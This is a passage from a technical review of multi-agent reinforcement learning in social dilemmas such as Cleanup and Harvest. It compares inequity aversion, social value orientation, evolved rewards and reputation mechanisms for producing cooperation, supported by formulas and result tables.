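| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

The Coin Game results agree well with the calculation. Taking a coin of the other player's colour earns an agent 1 and takes 2 from the other player, so the net reward is $1 - 2w$. This is still 0.5 when the ratio $w$ is 0.25, but falls to zero when $w$ is 0.5, where the agent presumably no longer has a reason to go to the coin.

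Harvest needs far more reward sharing. Guo and colleagues suggest that restraint is hard to learn on an open map, where one agent can strip any patch. In Gift Refinement, agents hand over tokens that become more valuable to the recipient, and their return falls by a third when the ratio drops from 1 to 0.75.

In Cleanup, sharing all reward (a ratio of 1) gave barely half the return of sharing at 0.5. Full sharing removes the conflict of interest between agents, but it does not guarantee that they learn to do well. When every agent receives the same reward, it is hard for any of them to tell which of its own actions helped (the credit assignment problem), and an agent that does nothing receives as much reward as one that works (the lazy agent problem).

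### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues started from a model of human choices that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. In it, a person dislikes having less than others and also dislikes having more. Adapted to games with many time steps, agent $i$'s reward becomes

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\, 0).$$

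Here $r_i^t$ is the extrinsic reward and $N$ is the number of agents. The $\alpha$ term is *disadvantageous* inequity aversion, a penalty for being behind. The $\beta$ term is *advantageous* inequity aversion, a penalty for being ahead. The comparison uses a smoothed record of each agent's rewards,

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t,$$

where $\lambda$, like the discount factor $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1. Without smoothing, two agents that eat equally often but on different steps would look unequal at every bite. Each agent can observe every player's smoothed reward.

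The smoothing also makes the penalties much larger than they look. The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Suppose the record decays by a factor of 0.975 per step, the value Wang and colleagues used for a similar record. One apple still counts half after 27 steps, and its contributions to the record add up to 40 over time. An agent that stays ahead of everybody therefore loses $0.05 \times 40 = 2$ in penalties, before discounting, for an apple that gave it a reward of 1.

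Unlike a weight on the co-player's payoff, the two terms can turn a single round of the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A lone defector is 3 ahead of its co-player and gets $2 - 3\beta$, which is worse than the 1 from mutual cooperation if $\beta > 1/3$. But a lone cooperator gets $-1 - 3\alpha$, which is always worse than the 0 from mutual defection, and a larger $\alpha$ only lowers that reward further. Aversion to being behind can help only if the agent can reduce the others' rewards, as it can with the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest.

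Experiments with groups of five agents match this division of labour. In Cleanup, five agents with advantageous inequity aversion learned a solution in which two of them cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. This worked only when most of the group had the aversion. Disadvantageous inequity aversion did not improve cooperation in Cleanup. In Harvest, advantageous aversion in all five agents brought only a small improvement, while disadvantageous aversion brought a large one, even when only one of the five had it.

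That one agent polices the others. With $\alpha = 5$ and four co-players, a single player who is 10 ahead reduces its reward by 12.5 on every step that the gap lasts, far more than the penalty for firing the beam. The others learn not to overharvest within its reach. The agents then eat apples sustainably, but they lose a huge part of the proceeds to fines.

Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what agents learn from each term. In Cleanup, the quickest way to stop being ahead is to clean, because cleaning grows apples for the others. Fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, being ahead is a noisy sign of having overharvested, since it also depends on where apples happened to grow. A fine, by contrast, arrives when and where the overharvesting happens.

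### Why delaying the reward removes its effect

Hughes and colleagues tested whether timing matters by delaying the intrinsic reward. The delay removed the benefit of advantageous inequity aversion in Cleanup and of disadvantageous inequity aversion in Harvest.

The delay experiment is good evidence that inequity aversion helps with temporal credit assignment, which means linking actions to their later consequences. Delaying the penalty barely alters how much it changes the payoffs from defecting over a whole episode, so the delay should have done little harm if only those totals mattered. But in an intertemporal dilemma, a learner has to connect eating an apple now with a bare patch hundreds of steps later, using a return that also reflects everything else it and four other agents did in between. The inequity terms respond within a few steps of eating the apple, which gives the learner an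 early substitute for that distant consequence.

The experiment does not separate the two effects completely. It establishes that the penalty has to be prompt. Whether a prompt signal would be enough without also making defection less profitable is another matter, and the theory that Hughes and colleagues offer relies on both. They consider short-term payoffs only, with $d$ for a defector, a smaller $c$ for a cooperator, and $x$ cooperators in a large group of $N$. A defector is ahead of the group's average by $(d-c)x/N$. With a penalty of $\beta$ on that lead, cooperation becomes the better choice even in the short run when

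$$d - \beta\,\frac{(d-c)\,x}{N} < c, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \frac{x}{N} > \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

So there is a tipping point in the number of cooperators. If $\beta$ stands for the accumulated weight of about 2 from the apple example, the tipping point is very roughly half the group. With fewer cooperators than that, an averse agent does better by defecting. Advantageous aversion can therefore take hold only if early learning happens to produce several cooperators at once, which according to Hughes and colleagues occurs in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

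### Social value orientation

Where inequity aversion fixes equality as the target, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let the target vary. They borrow *social value orientation* from psychology, where it describes how a person prefers to divide outcomes between self and others. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, the current division corresponds to an angle, and the agent pays a penalty for any distance between that angle and its preferred one:

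$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}, \qquad U_i = r_i - \kappa\,\lvert\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\rvert,$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the preference. An agent at 0° wants all the reward for itself, one at 45° wants equal shares, and one at 90° wants everything to go to the others. As in the work of Hughes and colleagues, the rewards are smoothed over time.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest with separate patches. Every agent had the same angle in some populations, while in others the angles varied around a mean. Equality runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

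| Population | Harvest: return | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents at 45° do surprisingly badly, perhaps because the formula for the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, not on their size. A group that collects one apple each satisfies a preference for equal shares as well as a group that collects a hundred each.

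Even when every agent in a group is altruistic, some must eat the apples for the group to earn any reward. McKee and colleagues found that most agents in these groups did the cooperative work while a few specialised in eating the apples, so a high total return could coincide with an equality of 0.29. In the mixed populations, agents with higher angles left the last apples of a patch alone more often, kept further away from others while harvesting, and went to clean the river while apples were still in view.

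McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the better results of the mixed populations, but the advantage may come from the angle instead. They trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, while the best mixed populations had a mean of 75°. At 45°, where both kinds exist, mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles went with a slightly higher median return in Harvest, but only when the mean was high. There was no significant effect in Cleanup. Guo and colleagues later found that the angle by itself had a very large effect in their own version of Cleanup, where returns rose from 51 at 45° to 1,060 at 67.5° and 1,411 at 90°.

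### Letting evolution choose the reward

All these rewards contain numbers that somebody has to choose. Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to choose theirs. Each agent's intrinsic reward came from a neural network with two hidden units, which took the smoothed rewards of all five players as input. While the agents' policies learned in the usual way, the algorithm copied and mutated the reward networks on a slower timescale, according to their fitness.

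When each of the 50 agents had its own reward network, scored by that agent's extrinsic return, and played with randomly chosen partners, the groups earned nothing in Cleanup and did only moderately better in Harvest than agents without such networks. The payoff table shows why. An agent whose $w$ is above one half cooperates and earns $-1 + 2q$, where $q$ is how often its partners cooperate. This is 1 less than the $2q$ a selfish agent earns with the same partners. Selection therefore removes the social reward, much as gradient learning removed reciprocity in the previous section, even though the group does worse without that reward.

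This changes if altruists mostly meet each other. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability $a$ and a random member of the population otherwise. If a fraction $x$ of the population is altruistic, altruists earn $-1 + 2[a + (1-a)x]$ and selfish agents earn $2(1-a)x$. Altruists earn $2a - 1$ more than selfish agents, so altruism spreads when $a > 1/2$. Biologists call the general condition Hamilton's rule.

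Wang and colleagues produced such meetings by *assortative matchmaking*. They ranked agents by recent cooperativeness (in Cleanup, the number of steps spent cleaning) and grouped those of similar rank. Returns became very high when agents also had reward networks, but matchmaking alone gave no improvement. Matchmaking also requires a reliable measure of cooperativeness, which agents in most settings do not have.

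Their other solution kept random matchmaking. All five players in an episode shared the same reward network, and the algorithm scored that network by the group's total return. This worked as well as both assortative matchmaking and hand-designed inequity aversion. The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was roughly enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network combined two large weights of opposite sign, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a way to keep others from overharvesting.

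The shared network is a form of group selection, and Du and colleagues comment that its success was to be expected, since selection on individual fitness does not by itself produce altruism. In effect, the experimenters moved the group's interest from the reward into the fitness function. Evolution added the form of the reward, which nobody had to design, and a signal that arrives soon enough to learn from.

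### How these rewards perform now

Inequity aversion performed worse in the most recent tests. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained PPO learners with several social rewards and ran each chosen setting eight times. In Harvest, with seven agents, groups using the inequity-aversion reward of Hughes and colleagues finished with a total return of −1,935. Their members almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In Cleanup, a strong penalty on being ahead led agents to stop eating, so the tuning procedure selected a weak one. These results don't refute the 2018 experiments, which used a different learning algorithm, group size and field of view, but they do suggest that the earlier success depended on careful settings.

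Mohamed and colleagues blame the smoothed rewards, which include only past rewards. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that has just cleaned, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

Agents can also earn equal rewards while depleting a shared resource. In the Harvest experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), inequity-averse agents earned almost equal rewards but left hardly any apples on the map, because agents that all overharvest at the same rate create no inequality to penalize. Agents whose reward combined altruism with fairness did better, collecting apples steadily throughout the episode.

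Plain benevolence produces more but divides the earnings and the work unequally. When Mohamed and colleagues rewarded agents for the others' average outcome, groups in Cleanup collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing for the whole run and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. The uniform altruists of McKee and colleagues split into workers and takers in the same way.

The variant that avoided it was a repaired form of inequity aversion. All the earlier methods require agents to see each other's rewards, but these agents never do. Each learns a model of its own reward, applies that model to what it observes the others doing, and adds an estimate of what it would earn in their position. Each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the total was only 12% lower.

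This repair is fragile. When agents could see only a 15-by-15 window of the map, the look-ahead estimated the others' prospects poorly and cooperation collapsed. The look-ahead also destroyed cooperation among agents given the true rewards. Wang and colleagues, also using a 15-by-15 window, had found that a forward-looking version of their reward networks was weaker and less stable than the backward-looking one. They explained that agents need good value estimates before such a reward becomes useful.

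Agents may also differ in how much they value a resource. Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, and no learner changed how the apples were divided in response. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tests inequity aversion and social value orientation under such asymmetries and proposes corrected versions of both. An agent that values apples more will appear to be ahead in reward even if it eats no more of them than the others, so an uncorrected penalty makes it hold back unnecessarily.

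### Guilt, envy and empathy

Hughes and colleagues write that their two reward terms may "colloquially" count as "reductionist models" of envy (at being behind) and guilt (at being ahead). Du and colleagues use the same words only as labels, and neither group claims that the agents feel anything.

Hughes and colleagues do claim that their agents behave similarly to people. They built small two-player games modelled on laboratory experiments in which people decide how much money to give a stranger. Agents with the guilt term pressed a button that gave apples away, even when this could only reduce their own supply. Agents with the envy term pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, without gaining any themselves. Selfish agents pressed neither button. People in the laboratory experiments often give something, typically between 10% and 50% of the money.

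Unlike guilt, which people usually feel about something they have done, the $\beta$ term penalises any lead, including one an agent gets by standing where apples happened to grow. Fehr and Schmidt proposed their model for human choices, but Hughes and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by searching for the values that worked best, so the weights are not measurements of people.

Mohamed and colleagues go somewhat further and speak of empathy. They distinguish estimating how another agent is doing from caring about it, and the reward model supplies the estimate. This fairly describes what the program computes. But the agents cooperate because the designers added caring to the objective, and the estimate only replaces a number that earlier agents could read directly.

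### Does changing the reward solve the dilemma or remove it?

Once $w$ exceeds one half, cooperation maximises the agent's reward. Readers who want to know how self-interested agents come to cooperate may feel that this doesn't answer their question.

Hughes and colleagues agree about joint reward, writing that training agents to maximise the group's total assumes away the emergence of altruism in individuals, which is what they want to study. They defend inequity aversion as a bias that many people have and that each agent applies for itself. This defence explains why the inequity-aversion term is interesting, but the term still changes the payoffs.

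McKee and colleagues have a better reply, based on a distinction from psychology between the *given* matrix, which contains the payoffs set by the rules, and the *effective* matrix, which contains the same outcomes as the player values them. People act on the effective matrix. On this view, social preferences are part of the player and leave the game unchanged. McKee and colleagues keep to this distinction in their experiments by measuring success by extrinsic reward rather than by the reward the agents learn from.

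How widely this approach applies depends on who controls the agents. A company that runs a whole fleet can set the agents' rewards as it likes, and it has solved its problem if the fleet then does better by the original measure. If the agents have different owners, each owner needs a reason to install a social reward. The results from the evolved networks are discouraging here, because the useful networks did not survive when partners were random and selection was individual. Owners could instead agree to exchange part of their rewards, and Du and colleagues describe work on the smallest exchange that resolves a given dilemma. But such an agreement needs enforcement, since each owner would rather receive a share than give one.

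The objection also overstates how much of the difficulty a new reward removes. With inequity aversion, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which agents can still get stuck in mutual defection. Even with a fully common reward, Guo and colleagues' agents reached about half the achievable return in Cleanup.

### Can selfish agents exploit social ones?

An agent with a fixed $w$ above one half cooperates with everyone, so a selfish co-player can take 2 from it every round. Du and colleagues contrast this unconditional altruism with reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat.

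Results from grid-world games support this. Guo and colleagues put agents trained on a common reward together with selfishly trained ones. On the open Harvest map, a single defector severely cut the others' returns. The cooperators kept leaving apples so that each patch could regrow, but the defector took the last ones and the patches did not regrow.

Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable". Their evidence, that Cleanup needs a group in which nearly everyone is averse, is somewhat indirect. It shows that cooperation fails in mixed groups, not that selfish agents gain at the expense of averse ones. The guilt term is zero for an agent that has fallen behind everyone else, so that term gives it no reason to keep cleaning.

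Envy offers some protection. In Harvest, one envious agent with a beam could restrain four others, but it took heavy fines to do so. In the 2026 runs, the same motive left the group with negative reward. Envy also targets agents poorly, because the penalty depends on who has more and not on how they got it. An agent that harvested carefully in a rich patch is as much a target as one that stripped a poor patch bare.

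## When does a reputation signal produce cooperation?

A *reputation signal* is information about an agent's past behaviour that others can observe and respond to. Unlike envy, it can single out the agents that overharvest.

Cooperation through reputation can involve a visible record of each agent's conduct, a motive for agents to care about their own records, and a rule for treating others based on their records, such as helping only agents in good standing. Experiments differ in which of these the designers supply. The rule can also create the motive, since an agent has reason to protect its good standing if others will refuse to help it without one.

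Tit-for-tat requires the same two players to meet again. With reputations, a stranger can return the favour, which game theorists call *indirect reciprocity*. Suppose everyone helps co-players in good standing and refuses those in bad standing, and both choices leave an agent's own standing good. An agent that refuses a good co-player saves the cost of helping. But its standing falls, so its next co-player refuses it, and it loses the benefit of help one round later. By helping in that round it recovers its standing. Helping therefore pays when

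$$\gamma > \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit}}.$$

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives this condition for all of the "leading eight", a set of strategies paired with rules for judging conduct, when everyone can see everyone's reputation. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, the discount factor must exceed one half, as it must for cooperation with tit-for-tat.

A *social norm* is a rule for judging conduct. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, helping is always good and refusing is always bad. An agent that refuses to help a defector therefore damages its own record, so it has no incentive to refuse (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*). The leading eight norms avoid this flaw by counting a good agent's refusal to help a bad one as justified.

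These results concern whether cooperation is stable once everybody follows the rule. Universal defection is also stable, because a good reputation brings no benefit if nobody acts on it.

### A built-in motive in Cleanup

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, gave their agents a record and a motive. The game was Cleanup, in which somebody has to leave the apples to clean the river. Each agent received the extrinsic reward plus

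$$u_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha\,(\bar c - c_i) & \text{if the agent has cleaned less than the average} \\ -\beta\,(c_i - \bar c) & \text{if it has cleaned at least as much,} \end{cases}$$

where $c_i$ is a running record of the agent's own cleaning and $\bar c$ is the group's average. Each agent had its own $\alpha$, between 2.4 and 3.0, and its own $\beta$, between 0.16 and 0.20. Cleaning less than the average therefore costs about fifteen times as much as cleaning more than the average by the same amount. McKee and colleagues interpret the large penalty as an aversion to having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the small one as an aversion to being taken advantage of. The formula has the same shape as inequity aversion, but it compares work done instead of reward received.

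The record fades by 3% per step, so a step of cleaning counts for about half as much after 23 steps and less than 5% as much after 100. An agent that has done its share of cleaning can therefore stop to eat, but only briefly.

In this model, the penalty for a bad record is part of the agent's own reward, so it applies even if no other agent responds to the record. The agents are independent learners. Each trains its own network on its view of the map and the cleaning records, without modelling how the others learn.

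McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in each of two conditions, with the same motive in both. In the identifiable condition, every agent received the whole group's cleaning records. In the anonymous condition, an agent received information about another agent's cleaning only while that agent was within nine squares, so an agent among the apples could miss most of the cleaning at the river. Groups of five then played seven episodes each.

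The team also recruited 120 people, who played in groups of five and earned half a penny per point. Every group played seven two-minute episodes in each condition. When players were identifiable, each had a different colour and bars showed how much everyone had cleaned. When they were anonymous, the other players looked alike and each person saw only their own bar.

| Group average | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | People, anonymous | People, identifiable |
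|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 299 | 422 | 337 | 396 |
| Total return | 339 | 604 | 982 | 1,227 |
| Territoriality | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Turn-taking | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Territoriality is 1 if the members' areas of the river do not overlap and 0 if they are identical. Turn-taking is 0 if one member takes every turn at the river and 1 if all five rotate. The two versions of the game had different settings, so the returns of agents and people are not directly comparable.

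The model correctly predicted the direction of all four changes. The territoriality and turn-taking results are more interesting, because earlier reputation experiments used abstract games that left no room to predict where or when players would act. The model was less accurate about the size of the changes. Identifiability raised the agents' return by 78% and the people's by 25%.

The evidence that people took turns is weak. If each turn at the river went to one of the five members at random, the score would be about 0.59, which is between the two human scores. The small rise could mean that more people did some cleaning, without rotating. The agents' 0.75 is well above chance, though the fading record may explain part of this, since it leads an agent to return to the river after a rest. Groups that took turns more also earned more, among both agents and people, but this is a correlation.

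The human participants already cared about their reputations. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous. The designers gave the agents a motive to care about reputation, which McKee and colleagues list among the model's assumptions. They also assume that everyone knows which actions improve a reputation. Their experiment is good evidence that a visible record matters to agents that already care about it and know how to read it, but it does not address how agents might come to do either.

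### Agreeing on what a label means

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach and gave agents reputations but no built-in motive to act on them. Ten Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs, which were redrawn every round. Each agent carried a label, 0 or 1. After every encounter, a central judge updated the labels by a norm called *stern judging*: an agent gets a 1 if it cooperates with a 1 or defects against a 0, and otherwise it gets a 0. The agents had to learn how to respond to the labels.

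Stern judging supports cooperation if agents follow what Anastassacos and colleagues call action rule 5, which is to cooperate with agents labelled 1 and defect against those labelled 0. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy whoever is doing well, predict 70 to 75% cooperation under this norm when the benefit is five times the cost. Most of the Q-learners instead ignored the labels and defected. At the same ratio, they cooperated little more than under a useless norm that labels everybody 0, and even when the benefit was ten times the cost, they reached only about 40% cooperation.

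A short calculation explains why. Suppose a share $s$ of an agent's possible co-players follow rule 5 and the rest always defect. A label of 1 then brings the benefit of cooperation in the next round with probability $s$, so it is worth paying for when

$$s > \frac{\text{cost}}{\gamma \cdot \text{benefit}}.$$

This condition is the same as the earlier one on the strength of reciprocity $k$, except that the response comes from a whole population instead of one co-player. Untrained agents barely respond to labels, so $s$ starts near zero and the learners defect, as two players with low $k$ do.

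Anastassacos and colleagues then added agents that always followed rule 5 and never learned. With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1 and their discount factor of 0.99, the calculated threshold is 20.2%. Cooperation jumped when two of the ten agents were fixed, which made reciprocators 22% of each learner's nine possible co-players. A single fixed agent would have made up only 11%. The same proportion was enough in populations of other sizes. The learners mostly adopted rule 5. Unconditional cooperation did not last, because under stern judging an agent that cooperates with a partner whose reputation is 0 gets a reputation of 0.

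*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) reports a similar pattern in populations divided into groups. Independent Q-learning lowered cooperation on average, and when the benefits of cooperation were low, the population needed some cooperators at the start.

The fixed agents also determine which label means good, since the labels themselves are arbitrary. Rule 10 reverses rule 5, so its players cooperate with a 0 and defect against a 1. Under stern judging, an agent that cooperates with a 0 gets a 0, and other rule-10 players then cooperate with it. A whole population can therefore cooperate with 0 as the good label.

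Cooperation suffers when the population splits between rule 5 and rule 10. Agents that follow rule 5 always end up with a 1, and those that follow rule 10 always end up with a 0. Each group cooperates within itself and defects against the other. In a large population with two equal groups, half of all encounters end in mutual defection, even though either rule would sustain full cooperation if everyone used it. This is a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on.

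Anastassacos and colleagues also tried an intrinsic reward they call introspection. Each agent's reward became a mixture of its payoff in the game and the payoff it would get by playing against itself. Both players make the same move in the imagined game, so defecting is never the better move there. This gives agents a reason to cooperate but doesn't help them agree on labels. Consistent with this, nearly 90% of the learned policies depended on labels, but agents were sometimes split between rules 5 and 10, and cooperation reached only about 75%. Combining the two remedies worked best. With introspection, fixing only 5% of the agents was enough for at least 90% cooperation.

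These results relied on a central judge. In a harder version, a randomly chosen agent judged each encounter and earned nothing for judging well. Without help, the learners defected. With half the population fixed, the learners still cooperated only 30% of the time, and adding introspection raised this to 80%. Most of them came to judge by image scoring while following rule 5, which Anastassacos and colleagues describe as a stable equilibrium. But the flaw in image scoring applies here too, because an agent that refuses to help a partner with reputation 0 gets a 0 itself. With a benefit of five times the cost, it would do better to help everyone, so it is unclear why the learners kept refusing.

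*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that agents can learn both parts from the game's rewards alone. Its method, COOPER, trains the rule for judging others together with the policy that uses those judgements, and its components are designed to handle the delayed and noisy feedback a judge receives. Norms and cooperation emerged together in self-play. This is a counterexample to the idea that the motive must be built in. It is weaker evidence about labels, because agents trained against copies of themselves are likely to interpret a label the same way.

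### Uncertain incentives

Agents may not know whether they are in a social dilemma. Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained ten agents across a range of two-player games. Each player either keeps 4 coins or puts them into a pot, which is multiplied by a factor $f$ and split equally. At $f = 1.5$, contributing costs a player 1 coin and gives the other 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At $f = 0.5$, both do best if neither contributes, and at $f = 3.5$, each player earns more by contributing, whatever the other does.

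In the main experiments, agents observed $f$ with random noise that had a standard deviation of 2, which is large for games that run from 0.5 to 3.5. Some populations also had labels with a version of stern judging, an introspective reward like that of Anastassacos and colleagues, or both. These are the rates of cooperation for deep Q-learners with no fixed agents:

| $f$ | Exact $f$ | Noisy $f$ | Noisy, labels | Noisy, introspection | Noisy, both |
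|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Noise destroyed most of the cooperation in the dilemma and more than half of it in the game where cooperating is simply the best move. Labels recovered part of the loss and introspection recovered more. Introspection also significantly raised cooperation at 0.5, where it makes both players poorer, so some of its effect is a general push towards cooperating. (The rise that labels alone produced at 0.5 was not significant.)

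Fixed agents had the same side effect. When 90% of the population followed the norm and the rest learned with labels, cooperation reached 0.98 in the dilemma but also 0.45 at $f = 0.5$. The fixed agents saw noisy values too, and often contributed when they should not have. Adding introspection to this population lowered cooperation at $f = 0.5$ to 0.13, but also reduced it in the dilemma.

When agents knew $f$ exactly, tabular Q-learners with labels learned to cooperate in the dilemma without any fixed agents, which seems to contradict Anastassacos and colleagues. Orzan and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. That explanation is hard to accept because the benefit in their game is only three times the cost, compared with five times in the earlier experiments, which should make cooperation harder.

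A difference in how agents were matched is a more likely explanation. Orzan and colleagues' agents stayed with the same co-player for 200 rounds, so a label mostly recorded how that co-player had just treated them. This is close to the one-round memory that Q-learners can learn Pavlov with. In the earlier study, a label had to carry information between strangers. Orzan and colleagues' tabular learners also made random moves only a tenth as often.

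### Paying for punishment with reputation

A norm may need enforcement, and a better reputation could reward the agents that enforce it. Dasgupta and Musolesi tested this in groups of five deep Q-learners that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma in episodes of ten rounds. Each agent had a public score that rose by 1 when the agent cooperated and by 2 when it punished a defector. The score fell by 1 when the agent defected and by 3 when it punished a cooperator.

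The score alone did not produce cooperation. Dasgupta and Musolesi therefore combined it with punishment. Agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment) or a player in another pair (third-party punishment). In some populations, agents could also use the scores to choose partners.

Whether cooperation emerged depended on how punishing a defector changed the punisher's own score. When it left the punisher 3 points worse off, agents did not learn to punish and no population learned to cooperate, even when agents could choose partners by reputation. When it left the punisher 2 points better off, every population learned to cooperate. Economists call the obstacle the second-order free-rider problem: everyone gains when somebody punishes defectors, but each agent does better if others do the punishing. Good standing did not make up for the punisher's loss in these experiments, although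 in principle it could have done so by attracting better partners. The designers had to reward punishment directly.

Reputation had only a small effect on cooperation here. In populations with direct punishment, agents did not see reputation scores when deciding whether to cooperate or punish. When their partners were also random, cooperation emerged without any use of reputation. Letting these agents choose partners by score raised cooperation a little and made it more stable. With third-party punishment, partner choice slightly slowed learning. Agents did, however, use the scores to pick cooperators almost every time.

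Populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated most and learned fastest, but had the lowest total reward because some agents kept punishing cooperators. Populations with only direct punishment cooperated somewhat less but had the highest total reward, because they had almost stopped punishing by the end.

### Reputation as a weight on others' payoffs

*Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) points out that most models that combine reputation with Q-learning change the payoffs or who meets whom. This makes it hard to isolate what agents learn from the reputation information itself. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the reputations that agents assign to their neighbours alter those neighbours' rewards. Cooperators earn less than defectors at first, but more once agents have learned to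 assign suitable reputations.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, leave the game's payoffs alone and let reputation change how agents weigh social information. Ten thousand Q-learners sit on a grid and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection pays 0, and defecting always earns $\delta$ more than cooperating. An agent's reputation moves up a step when it cooperates and down a step when it defects, between 0 and 1. If $r$ is the average reputation of an agent's neighbours, the agent learns from

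$$(1 - r) \times \text{own payoff} + r \times \text{neighbours' average payoff}.$$

Cooperating costs the agent $\delta$ per game and gives each neighbour $1 + \delta$ in one of that neighbour's four games. The agent therefore learns to cooperate when

$$r\,\frac{1+\delta}{4} > (1-r)\,\delta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > \frac{4\delta}{1 + 5\delta}.$$

In the simulations, populations could reach full cooperation when $\delta$ was at most 0.42. Around 0.47, the same settings led to either full defection or about 80% cooperation, depending on the random starting state. At higher values, cooperation collapsed in every population.

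The formula helps to explain the sudden collapse. Reputations start at 0.5 on average, which is the threshold at $\delta = 1/3$, so a typical neighbourhood favours cooperation from the beginning when $\delta$ is below 1/3. Above 1/3, cooperation has to spread from clusters that happen to have good reputations. Even at $\delta = 1$ the threshold is only two thirds, so a neighbourhood of fully reputable cooperators would still favour cooperation, but at high temptation defection spreads before such clusters can grow.

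Zhao and colleagues conclude that reputation can promote cooperation without directly rewarding it. This is true of the game's payoffs, but reputation changes the reward the agents learn from. In effect, $r$ serves as $w$, the weight on a co-player's payoff, and reputation sets its size. This makes the agents harder to exploit than agents with a fixed $w$, because an agent surrounded by known defectors goes back to weighing only its own payoff. The protection is coarse because the weight depends on the neighbourhood's average reputation, so a lone defector among three reputable cooperators still benefits from their reputations.

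### What the signal needs besides

A reputation signal alone makes cooperation a possible equilibrium among strangers, but independent learners usually fail to reach it. They do reach it if enough others already respond to the labels in the same way, or if their reward favours cooperation or a good standing. The main exception is COOPER, which learns from the game's rewards alone but needs a purpose-built architecture and self-play. None of these methods requires an agent to represent how its co-players learn. The fixed reciprocators change what the others learn, but only because their designers chose a rule that would have that effect.

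## Is it enough to predict what other agents will do?

A few agents with a fixed reciprocal rule can teach a population of learners to cooperate, but someone has to write that rule. An agent that could predict its co-players' policies might instead work out when to cooperate by finding a *best response*, the policy that earns it the most reward against the policies it predicts.

Even with perfect prediction, the best response to an unconditional defector or an unconditional cooperator is to defect, and cooperating with a reciprocator is best only if the agent is patient enough. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) calculates the returns against tit-for-tat when the payoffs are 5 for temptation, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for lone cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.6, always cooperating returns 7.5, always defecting 6.5, and alternating between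 the two 7.8, so an agent that predicts tit-for-tat perfectly will defect every other round. At 0.8, always cooperating is best, returning 15.0 compared with 13.9 for alternating.

So better prediction alone does not produce cooperation. The methods that achieve cooperation using a model of the co-player all add something to that model.

### Paying agents for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a reward. Their agents earn $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the extrinsic reward and $c$ measures how much the agent's last action changed what the others did. For agent $k$,

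$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\, p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j) \;\Big\|\; \sum_{\tilde a} p(a_t^j \mid \tilde a, s_t^j)\, p(\tilde a \mid s_t^j) \Big].$$

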